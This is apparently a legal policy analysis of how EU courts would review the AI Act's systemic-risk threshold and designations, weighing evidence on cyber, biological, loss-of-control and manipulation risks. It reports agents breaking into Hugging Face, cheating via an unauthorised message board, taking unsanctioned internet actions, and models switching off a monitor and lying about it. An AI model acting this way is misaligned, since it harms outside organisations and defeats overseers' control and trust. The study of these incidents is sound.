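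The other main drawback of testing is that it can only be done once a model exists, whereas a provider can calculate compute before training. General benchmarks also do not measure whether a model is dangerous. The Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes combining capability tests with safety tests, but describes the safety tests as still in development.

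### Reach, cost and the developer

A regulator could also look at how many people use a model. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the number of people who interact with a model directly. Its main concern is bias. A model whose answers always favour one side of a political question may have little effect on any one user, but a large effect on public debate if millions use it.

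They say a model need not be at the frontier to cause this kind of harm, which they think is probably less severe than the harm people fear from frontier capabilities but almost certainly happening already. Classifying models by reach would therefore cover a different group of models, for different reasons. A model's reach is also known only after release, and a classification based on reach alone would face the objection that systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.

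A threshold based on training cost would be much like the present one. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, well below the "tens of millions of euros" in the Commission's late-2024 answers. The price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year, so the regulator would have to adjust for prices as well as efficiency. People also disagree about whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

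The EU could instead regulate the developer. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) mentions this option as developer-focused governance. The duties might apply, for example, to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year. Whether a company distilled a large model into a small one would matter less, because the same company would be responsible for both. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, combines the two approaches. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

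A threshold based on company spending would miss a small company that found a very efficient method, and it could burden a large company's harmless models. The Act classifies models, so the Commission couldn't introduce such a threshold by delegated act. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act first.

### What the evidence is worth under Pfizer

In a challenge to the threshold itself, the Joint Research Centre's studies should not count directly for or against the legislature, because they appeared more than a year after it adopted the Act. But the EU could cite the older research they draw on, including the work on scaling laws, which was already available. The largest known training run in June 2024 also used only five times as much compute as the threshold. This evidence is probably enough to show that the link between compute and capabilities was "adequately backed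 up" by data, and more than conjecture. Showing that such capabilities cause harm would require separate evidence.

The EU would find it harder to show that experts had assessed the threshold before it became law. The Joint Research Centre advised on the Act from 2020, but it began its internal study of the technical questions in Chapter V only after the political agreement of December 2023. One of the study's clear conclusions was that more scientific work was needed. A court applying *Pfizer* strictly would count this against the EU, but one following *Afton* might accept the published research instead.

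The evidence helps a provider more when it contests a recent decision, because the Commission has to consider the data available when it decides. Suppose a provider whose model was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP submits benchmark results well behind the frontier, and the Commission rejects its rebuttal mainly because of the training compute. The provider could reply that experts recruited by the Commission's own science service advised raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, partly because older models above 10^25 probably pose no systemic risk. It could add that under *Pfizer* the Commission needs scientific reasons to depart from its experts' advice. The Commission could answer that these experts are not its expert committee and that it never adopted their advice. It would still have to examine all the relevant evidence carefully, and a rejection that ignored both the studies and the provider's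 results would be at serious risk of annulment.

The same studies would help the Commission if it designated a model below the threshold. A training compute of 3 × 10^24 floating-point operations would not be a sufficient defence for the provider, since DeepSeek-V3 used about that much and outscored GPT-4o. The Commission would still need evidence about the particular model, because the studies show only that low training compute does not rule out advanced capabilities.

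## Evidence that highly capable models can cause large-scale harm

Even if training compute predicts capabilities, the EU also needs evidence that the most capable models create a risk of serious, large-scale harm. Evidence from before June 2024, when the legislature completed the Act, is mainly relevant to the threshold. The Commission could use everything published since then to support a new designation.

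EU judges have no fixed ranking of evidence, but they generally consider who produced a document and for what purpose. Peer review helps but is not required. Much of the evidence on AI comes from the companies that make the models, which would normally count against it. But in *JFE Engineering* (2004), a steel-tube cartel case, the Court of First Instance treated statements against a company's own interests as particularly reliable. A company that admits its models broke into somebody else's servers is making such a statement, although it may also want to advertise how capable they are.

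### What the legislature could have known in June 2024

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says that the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks" two years before AISI's April 2026 tests. No model completed any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. The models over the threshold in June 2024 therefore performed poorly at hacking, at least in AISI's tests.

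The evidence on biological weapons was no stronger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) cites three public studies from 2023 and 2024, which mostly concerned planning and finding information, not laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) also reviews early studies of "uplift", or how much better people do with AI than without it. Those studies found no effect or a small one that was generally not statistically significant. In 2024 AISI first tested a model that beat biology PhD holders on its set of biology questions, but making a weapon takes much more than answering questions.

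The legislature apparently had no test showing that an existing model could cause large-scale harm. It had evidence that models were improving, and warnings from governments and the heads of AI companies. A provider would say that inferring a risk of such harm from this evidence is conjecture.

The EU's best reply is that *Pfizer* also concerned a future danger, because even Denmark's state laboratory saw no serious risk from virginiamycin at the time. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory could examine an existing resistance gene, whereas the EU was guarding against abilities that no model yet had. A court would probably accept the 2024 evidence, because the duties are fairly light and the experts' concern was serious, but that evidence is one of the weaker parts of the case for the threshold.

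### Cyberattacks in tests

The evidence from 2026 is much better. In April, AISI published its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time. AISI also ran it ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of the ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

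A month later, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. It would matter more to a court that models from two rival companies could complete the attack at all. The newer version of Mythos Preview also solved a second simulated network, which the earlier version had failed to solve, in three of ten attempts.

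AISI also measures the length, in human working time, of the longest tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, but AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. It warns that the trend is not a prediction. A court would presumably treat the individual tests as good evidence of what models can do, but give the trend less weight if the Commission used it as a forecast.

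The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no active defenders, the models were not penalised for setting off alarms, and AISI gave them network access at the start. AISI says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In *Pfizer*'s terms, these tests establish a hazard but reveal little about how probable the harm is.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, finds strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their cyber operations. One developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work in an intrusion. But according to the report, it is uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. It describes AI's role in the growth of data and password theft as limited, and reports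 no known attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish.

### The break-ins of July 2026

That last finding was out of date within months. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills, looking for the answers to the test. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyber tasks, but nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI concluded that the capabilities seen in AISI's evaluations "do apply in real-world settings".

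OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, Hugging Face had security staff, who detected and stopped the agents only after they had got in.

OpenAI let two outside organisations examine the agents' behaviour: METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other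 cheat and that 700 of them joined the attack.

This investigation is only partly independent. METR took no payment, and the investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI supplied the roughly 1,300 transcripts and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July. The extent of the security breach was outside their remit. A court could rely on their findings about how the agents behaved, but it would need the companies' own accounts to assess the damage. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted its part, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI invented the episode for publicity.

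A week after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI noticed that agents in one of its own tests had done something similar. It had run a single cyber challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs (about 8%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A court would have little reason to doubt this account, because it is a public body's report of its own failure.

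A provider could object that none of these events caused damage on the scale the Act describes, and that companies do not normally sell models with their refusals reduced. The point about refusals is unlikely to help much, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason not to classify a model. As for scale, the Council banned virginiamycin without proof that resistance passed from farm animals to people, whereas investigators have directly observed AI models attacking real organisations. The cyber evidence is therefore at least as good as that in *Pfizer*, and the risk seems adequately backed by data, at least for the most capable recent models.

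### Biological weapons

The best evidence against a large risk is the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks resembling the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

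Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

However, a provider couldn't use the trial to prove that the models are safe. The team had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the team monitored. The trial is decent evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but its results are consistent with both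 no benefit and a worrying one.

The study has some advantages as legal evidence because the researchers registered its design in advance and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI. However, it is a preprint, and one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies that also had a representative on the advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design. The researchers warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case at the frontier. The study left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder, but a determined person might use the models better than these participants did.

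*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger effect for work done on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four task sets that experts also attempted. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. The two studies are compatible because someone can know what an experiment requires and still be unable to perform it.

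In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released at least one model with extra safeguards after tests related to biological or chemical weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking as having "high capability" in this area, though the company lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would show that Claude Opus 4 had passed the company's threshold. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning.

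These findings are less useful in court than they look. The companies' concern is probably sincere, since they gain little from admitting that a product might help someone make a weapon. But failing to rule out a danger is not evidence of it. If the Commission cited only a company's inability to prove its model safe, it would come close to demanding zero risk, which *Pfizer* forbids. Anthropic's own trial is more helpful to the Commission, because it found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. However, Anthropic reported this result itself, and Hong and colleagues' larger trial of laboratory work found no clear benefit.

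Experts disagree about how much all this matters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still stop most novices. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise. Part of the danger comes from specialised biological tools, many of which may not be general-purpose models under the AI Act. In one survey of the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. The EU doesn't have to address every source of a risk at once, which is an answer to any provider who says it is regulating the wrong software.

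Of the four kinds of harm, this one most resembles that of virginiamycin, the antibiotic in *Pfizer*. Good laboratory and computer results support the start of the causal chain, there is a plausible way for harm to follow, and experts are worried. The middle of the chain is unproven, and the most direct test of it was inconclusive. In *Pfizer*, the Council won even though the EU's own committee had found no immediate risk. Because an epidemic could be both severe and irreversible, a court would probably accept the present evidence as more than conjecture for the most capable models. The Commission would still be wise to present its cyber evidence first.

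### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "loss of control" as situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The experts it surveys disagree about whether this could plausibly lead to catastrophes such as human extinction. It concludes that current systems show early signs of the abilities needed to cause loss of control, but not at a sufficient level.

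Those signs came mostly from artificial tests. In one experiment, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and some switched off a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. A court might reasonably ask how often anybody gives such an instruction.

The Hugging Face incident is better evidence because nobody staged it. OpenAI says its agents first used the unauthorised message board on 12 May. A team noticed some of the activity later that month, but the people who led the response to an outage in early July did not understand what was going on. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July. Some of its agents had therefore been communicating without authorisation for about ten weeks. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but it regained control once it understood the problem, and Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed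 motivated to deceive people.

A limited loss of control, in which agents ignore restrictions and harm outsiders until somebody notices, has therefore already been observed, while a catastrophic loss of control is still a forecast. Expert disagreement does not by itself make a risk hypothetical, but the Commission would have trouble relying on the catastrophic risk alone when an international expert report concludes that current systems cannot cause such a catastrophe. The Commission could respond that the report's evidence predates July 2026, but it would then have to explain which of the missing abilities models have since acquired.

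### Manipulation

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI-generated text can be as effective in experiments as human writing at changing people's beliefs. Real-world use for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. Several sources describe different groups using AI to run covert influence campaigns on a larger scale, and the report concludes from this that AI has probably contributed to the high level of such campaigns. Labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and users who know a lot about AI are just as likely to be deceived as other users.

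The report also describes large gaps in the evidence. Some studies found lasting effects, but researchers know little about how well those effects hold up in realistic conditions, or whether AI can make people believe false things as easily as true ones. Soares quotes the policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald, who says that AI can persuade people even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. A court would probably accept this, but the Commission would still have to show damage to an election or to public debate, or at least good reasons to expect it.

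Evidence of manipulation would also have to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Propagandists were effective before AI, and a cheap model well behind the frontier could supply a campaign if it wrote as well as an ordinary person. The risk of manipulation is more than conjecture, but the evidence does not establish that the most advanced models make it much worse, so this risk alone would be a poor basis for classifying a model.

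### Evidence about one model and evidence about many

A finding about one model can support a decision on that model, but a general rule needs evidence that the danger is common to the models it covers. The evidence varies in how widely it applies across models and in how reliable it is.

| Evidence | Source | Kind | Models it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated attacks, 2026 | Government body | Test | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and several weaker models |
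| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Developer, partly checked by outsiders | Observed event | Mainly one unreleased OpenAI model |
| AISI's own incident, July 2026 | Government body | Observed event | Several |
| Trial by Hong and colleagues, 2025 | Researchers, with some industry funding; preprint | Randomised trial | Leading models of mid-2025, as a group |
| Computer-based study by Zhang, 2026 | Researchers; preprint | Comparison of novices with and without AI | Several |
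| Developers' findings on weapons, 2025 | Self-reported | Tests and a company's judgment | One model at a time |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Over 100 experts, with outside review | Review of research | General-purpose AI as a whole |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest equivalent to the expert reports in *Pfizer*, and the EU and other bodies nominated members of its advisory panel. But several of the *Pfizer* reports recommended action against the antibiotics, and this one makes no policy recommendations. The Commission could cite it as evidence of the state of the science, but not to support the choice to classify a model.

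The evidence on cyberattacks is now fairly good and covers a whole class of models. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems. It also found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in mid-2026, was only four to seven months behind the frontier, so models from more than one company have this capability. In *Alpharma*, the court accepted evidence about related antibiotics. The Commission might similarly use AISI's results when it assesses a similar but less thoroughly tested model.

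But the class consists of the most capable recent models, not every model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A model from 2024 could exceed that threshold and still have failed all of AISI's expert-level tasks. The newer evidence therefore supports having a systemic-risk category, but offers only weak support for keeping its boundary at 10^25.

The Hugging Face break-in is hard to use as evidence about any single model. The model mainly responsible was never on the market, so the Commission probably could not classify it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale, but Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to Sol. If the Commission cited the break-in to show that Sol was dangerous, OpenAI could answer that most of the evidence concerned a different model. Tests of Sol itself would avoid this objection.

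## How a court would review a decision on a single model

The Commission can take two kinds of decision about a model's systemic-risk status that its provider could challenge: it can reject the provider's rebuttal or designate the model. No court has reviewed either kind. The closest rulings concern two other EU laws that give companies a special status once they pass a numerical threshold. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its threshold at 45 million monthly users. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes extra rules on "gatekeepers", the large platforms that many businesses need to reach customers.

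### Zalando and Amazon

Zalando is a German online fashion shop that sells its own stock and lets other traders sell through a "partner programme". The DSA covers only the partner programme. The Commission had counted all 83 million users towards the threshold. Zalando argued that people who bought only from Zalando itself should not count, according to Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation*.

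The General Court dismissed Zalando's action on 3 September 2025 (T-348/23). According to Gazette.ie's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge*, Zalando could not tell which users had seen its partners' offers, so the judges let the Commission assume that all of them had. They also rejected Zalando's arguments about legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality. Zalando said it would appeal.

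The court ruled similarly in October 2026 in a case about Stripchat, an adult webcam site. Its provider, Technius, had reported about 31 million users after subtracting 49% for visitors who left after one page. The Commission thought the original count already excluded these visitors, and used a figure of about 62 million to designate the site. According to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission may reject a company's figures if it gives sufficient reasons, and need not do analyses that the company has not done.

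AI providers should therefore keep good records. For example, the Commission lets them leave out compute spent on failed experiments, but it will probably count that compute if they cannot separate it from the rest.

In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), Amazon accepted that its store had more than 45 million users but challenged the validity of that threshold. The General Court first held that Amazon was entitled to do so, because the Commission had applied the threshold when it designated the store, and the designation would be invalid if the threshold was (paragraphs 37 and 38).

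Amazon then lost on the substance. It argued that online marketplaces cannot cause "systemic" risks because they are not connected to one another as banks are. The court replied that the DSA covers risks to society that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, and that such risks do not require a connected system (paragraph 70). This weakens Carey's complaint that the AI Act borrowed an unsuitable term from finance. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, reads the judgment as giving decisive weight to reach, scale and disproportionate effects on society, but still thinks it useful to compare the DSA with the way the EU supervises banks.

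The court cited Amazon's own advertising rules, which banned misleading, discriminatory and political advertisements, as evidence that people could use a marketplace to spread such content. If an AI company publishes a plan to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, the Commission will probably quote the plan in the same way.

Amazon also proposed less burdensome alternatives, such as judging each platform by its effects or using a presumption companies could rebut. The court held that a law must be manifestly inappropriate to be unlawful, and that the existence of a less restrictive option is not enough (paragraphs 58 and 79). Judging platforms individually would also have taken longer and cost more. Since the AI Act has the kind of rebuttable presumption Amazon wanted, it is easier to defend on this point than the DSA. Éditions Francis Lefebvre's *Le Tribunal de l'UE valide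 les dispositions du DSA* notes that Amazon had reportedly announced an appeal.

### ByteDance

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it exceeds certain thresholds for size and number of users. When it notifies the Commission, the company may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, it is not one. Article 52(2) of the AI Act uses almost the same words, so the DMA case brought by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, is the best available guide to how a court would review the rejection of such arguments.

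TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022. ByteDance argued that its market value came mainly from China, and that businesses could reach TikTok's users on the other social networks they used. The Commission rejected these arguments in September 2023 without opening a fuller investigation, and the General Court dismissed ByteDance's action in July 2024 (T-1077/23).

ByteDance asked for an expedited procedure and offered to drop some of its arguments in return. The court agreed, and ruled only eight months after ByteDance sued. An AI provider could make the same request, and might then get a judgment while people are still using its model.

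In *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024), the General Court confirmed that the company bears the burden of proof. The company may use any evidence, numerical or not, that relates directly to the presumptions (paragraph 51). But the evidence must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question, and raising doubts is not enough (paragraph 71). The Commission may not require evidence that conclusively disproves the presumption (paragraph 66).

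The court also found that the Commission had made errors, but it upheld the decision because the Commission's other reasons were sufficient. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* describes two of the errors. The Commission had wrongly dismissed ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant, and it had never told ByteDance that it believed the company had an "ecosystem" of connected services, which ByteDance denied having. An AI provider would likewise have to find an error that could have changed the result.

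ByteDance appealed, and the Court of Justice held a hearing in May 2026. On 15 October, Advocate General Biondi advised the Court to dismiss the appeal, though it had asked him to address only part of it. *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that Biondi would require the company's arguments to be "genuinely compelling", with no easily identifiable weaknesses. If they met that standard, he would require the Commission to open an investigation, although the DMA provides only that it "may". According to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, the judges were expected to rule within months, and they follow such opinions in about four out of five cases.

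Companies have had more success with the Commission than in court. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser outright. According to Wolters Kluwer, every service whose rebuttal went to a full investigation avoided designation, including Microsoft's Bing and Apple's iMessage.

An AI provider could argue that the standard in ByteDance is too strict for the AI Act. The General Court derived it from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the DMA, but Article 52 of the AI Act contains only "exceptionally". Biondi called the General Court's use of that word unfortunate, which suggests that the standard rests mainly on "manifestly". Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in ByteDance, so the standard is hardly an established principle.

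The Commission would reply that Article 52 requires the provider to "demonstrate" that its model poses no systemic risk, whereas a company under the DMA only has to cast enough doubt on the presumption to get an investigation. The AI Act has no such investigation stage, so the provider has to persuade the Commission in one attempt. These points support opposite conclusions, and a court might well apply the same standard as in ByteDance.

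The rule on late evidence is harder to apply to AI models. The General Court refused to consider rebuttal evidence that ByteDance had not given the Commission, and Biondi would require providers to submit all such evidence with the notification. But a provider may have to notify the Commission before its model is finished, when it can only forecast the benchmark results. A strict rule would exclude the best evidence from providers that notified early. A court therefore has a good reason to let a provider add test results until the Commission decides.

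### What carries over to a precaution case

The EU can cite the Zalando, Amazon and ByteDance rulings to show that a simple number may determine which companies have extra duties, and that a company seeking an exception has to produce the evidence. But these were not precaution cases, and the judges did not apply the *Pfizer* tests.

The user thresholds in the Digital Services Act (DSA) have a clearer purpose than the compute threshold in the AI Act. A platform's user numbers show how many people it could expose to a harmful product or post, and 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population. Training compute doesn't measure exposure or harm. The Commission also considered other criteria for the DSA in an impact assessment before the law was adopted, but it published no such assessment of the compute threshold.

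A court could combine the two lines of cases without much difficulty. The provider would have to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, just as ByteDance had to show that it was not a gatekeeper. The Commission would still have to examine the provider's evidence to the standard that *Pfizer* requires.

### What the Commission must do before it decides

The classic judgment on this is *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991). A university in Munich had imported an electron microscope from Japan and wanted an exemption from customs duty. The Commission refused because it believed a European company made an equivalent microscope. It relied on a group of experts whose opinion it always followed in such cases.

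The Court of Justice held the decision invalid without having to decide which microscope was better. Nothing showed that the experts knew enough about chemistry, biology and geography, the fields in which the university wanted to use the microscope. The university had been unable to put its case to them, and the Commission had not explained its decision properly.

It required the same careful and impartial examination that the General Court later required in *Alpharma*, and held that the authority must also hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. For an AI model, the Commission would have to:

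- obtain and read the evidence that bears on the model's capabilities, including evidence that favours the provider;
- tell the provider which facts it intends to rely on, and take the provider's answer seriously;
- explain its conclusion well enough for the provider to contest it and for a court to check it.

The Commission's advisers also need expertise in the risk they are assessing. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) announced Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. His expertise would be useful for judging a coding agent, but the Commission would need someone else to judge whether a model can help design a virus.

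The Commission does not have to consult the Scientific Panel before every decision. But if the panel has given its opinion and the Commission disagrees, *Pfizer* requires the Commission to give reasons at the same scientific level. For example, if the panel thought a model was too weak at hacking to count as high-impact, the Commission could cite better tests in which the model had more time or better tools.

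### A model well behind the frontier

Suppose that in December 2026 a company notifies the Commission of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations. If the largest training runs have reached about 7 × 10^27 operations, as projected, the model used 1/350 of the compute of the largest. In its rebuttal, the company submits benchmark results that put the model roughly level with the leading models of 2024. The Commission rejects the rebuttal in March 2027.

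The six *Pfizer* tests would apply as follows:

1. No proof needed. The Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous or even advanced. The presumption applies until the provider produces good evidence against it.
2. No conjecture. Once the provider has done so, the Commission cannot reject the results just because the model might have abilities that nobody has found. It would need a concrete reason to suspect them, such as a test in which the model did much better with more computing time.
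3. Adequate data at the time. The Commission must consider what was available in March 2027. This includes the Joint Research Centre's studies and recent results for the models at the frontier.
4. A thorough and expert assessment. Somebody qualified has to check how the provider ran its tests and, if there is any doubt, preferably repeat some of them. A quick comparison of two compute figures would not be thorough.
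5. A political choice of acceptable risk. If the results are borderline, the Commission may err on the side of caution. But Article 52(2) asks the provider to show that its model presents no systemic risks, and a court would have to read this in a way that does not demand zero risk.
6. Scientific reasons for departing from experts. This applies fully if the Scientific Panel has advised that the model is not among the most advanced.

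A court would uphold the Commission's decision if the file contained a reasoned answer to the benchmark results. The Commission might find that the provider had tested an early version of the model, or had left out the tools that customers would use. A technical fault can also make a capable model look weak, as happened when Hobbhahn and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1. If the Commission found one of these problems, explained it to the provider and considered the reply, judges would be very unlikely to replace its assessment with their own.

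A decision that relied on compute alone would not survive review. The provider already admits that its model is over the threshold, and argues that compute misrepresents this particular model. Repeating the compute figure in response would make the presumption impossible to rebut. The General Court rejected a similar result in ByteDance when it refused to read the DMA in a way that would have made one of its presumptions irrebuttable (paragraph 50).

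The court might not annul a decision just because the Commission ignored one of the provider's benchmarks. If the Commission had three other good reasons, the court could treat the omission as harmless, as it did with ByteDance's turnover. The provider would have a better case if the ignored benchmark was the main evidence that its model lagged behind, because the Commission would have missed a relevant factor, as the experts did in the titanium dioxide case.

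The provider's file matters just as much. It should cover several subjects and include the raw results, the test settings and a comparison with the leading models at the time of notification. Testing by an outside party would make it more credible. The provider should also test for specific dangers such as cyberattacks, since a model with mediocre average scores could still be unusually good at hacking. If the file contained only a few favourable scores from a marketing page, the Commission could reject it with fairly brief reasons.

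### A biological model below the threshold

ESM3, released in 2024 by the company EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins. A user enters part of a protein's sequence or structure, or keywords for its function, and the model predicts the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3 as such a model, even though its reported training compute of 1.07 × 10^24 operations is about a tenth of the threshold.

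One paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and argues that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. It expresses particular concern that anyone can download the smallest version of the model.

The Commission would first have to show that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, because only such models can be classified as a systemic risk. This is a question of law, so judges would decide it for themselves instead of looking only for manifest errors.

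Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose model to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". ESM3 can predict a protein's structure, suggest its function and design new sequences. These are arguably distinct tasks, but they all concern proteins. The Commission's guidelines weigh against designation. They treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. They give models of physical systems as an example of models that don't qualify.

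Qureshi and colleagues make the good counterargument that Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs the Commission should consider. The legislature must have had some biological models in mind, but it may only have meant general models that can also read such sequences. The Commission could depart from its guidelines, since it calls the language criterion indicative and promises to consider each case individually, but it would have to explain why. Revising the guidelines first would be safer.

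EvolutionaryScale could also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models developed solely for scientific research. This argument is weaker for versions that it offers commercially.

The Commission would then have to decide which ESM3 it was designating. There are three versions, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, and only the smallest is free to download. Qureshi and his co-authors attribute the 1.07 × 10^24 operations to this version, but the usual formula gives a much lower figure:

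6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

The reported figure fits the largest version much better. If it belongs to that version, training the downloadable model took well under even the 10^23 operations in the guidelines. A designation that attributed the figure to the downloadable model would then contain a plain factual error about one of the criteria in Annex XIII.

The Commission might try to avoid this by treating the three versions as one model. In July 2026 the General Court let the Commission treat Apple's App Stores for different devices as a single service under the DMA because they all connect app developers with users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The comparison does not seem very helpful, because the AI Act focuses on what a model can do, and versions that differ 70-fold in size may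 have quite different abilities.

Under the *Pfizer* tests, the Commission would not have to prove that anyone has used ESM3 to cause harm (test 1), and it could decide that even a small chance of a pandemic is unacceptable (test 5). It would find it harder to offer more than conjecture (test 2) and to produce adequate data (test 3). Qureshi and his co-authors acknowledge that their risk ratings are subjective and that nobody has validated them by measurement. Their model of an attack also treats the practical obstacles, such as getting materials and a laboratory, as a single step. They cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk.

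The Council acted despite disagreement of this kind in *Pfizer*, but it had laboratory studies to rely on. The nearest equivalent for ESM3 would be an experiment comparing protein engineers who used the model with others who used older tools, on safe substitutes for dangerous tasks. Researchers have used ESM3 to design a new fluorescent protein, which is evidence that it can produce working proteins, but not of how much it would help someone make a pathogen.

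The assessment would also need experts in virology and protein design (test 4), just as assessing the Munich microscope required experts who understood its uses. They would have to consider that EvolutionaryScale reported removing viral and toxin sequences from the training data of the downloadable version. Unlike teaching a chatbot to refuse requests, this limits what the model learns. If the Scientific Panel thought the remaining risk was small, the Commission would need scientific grounds to disagree (test 6).

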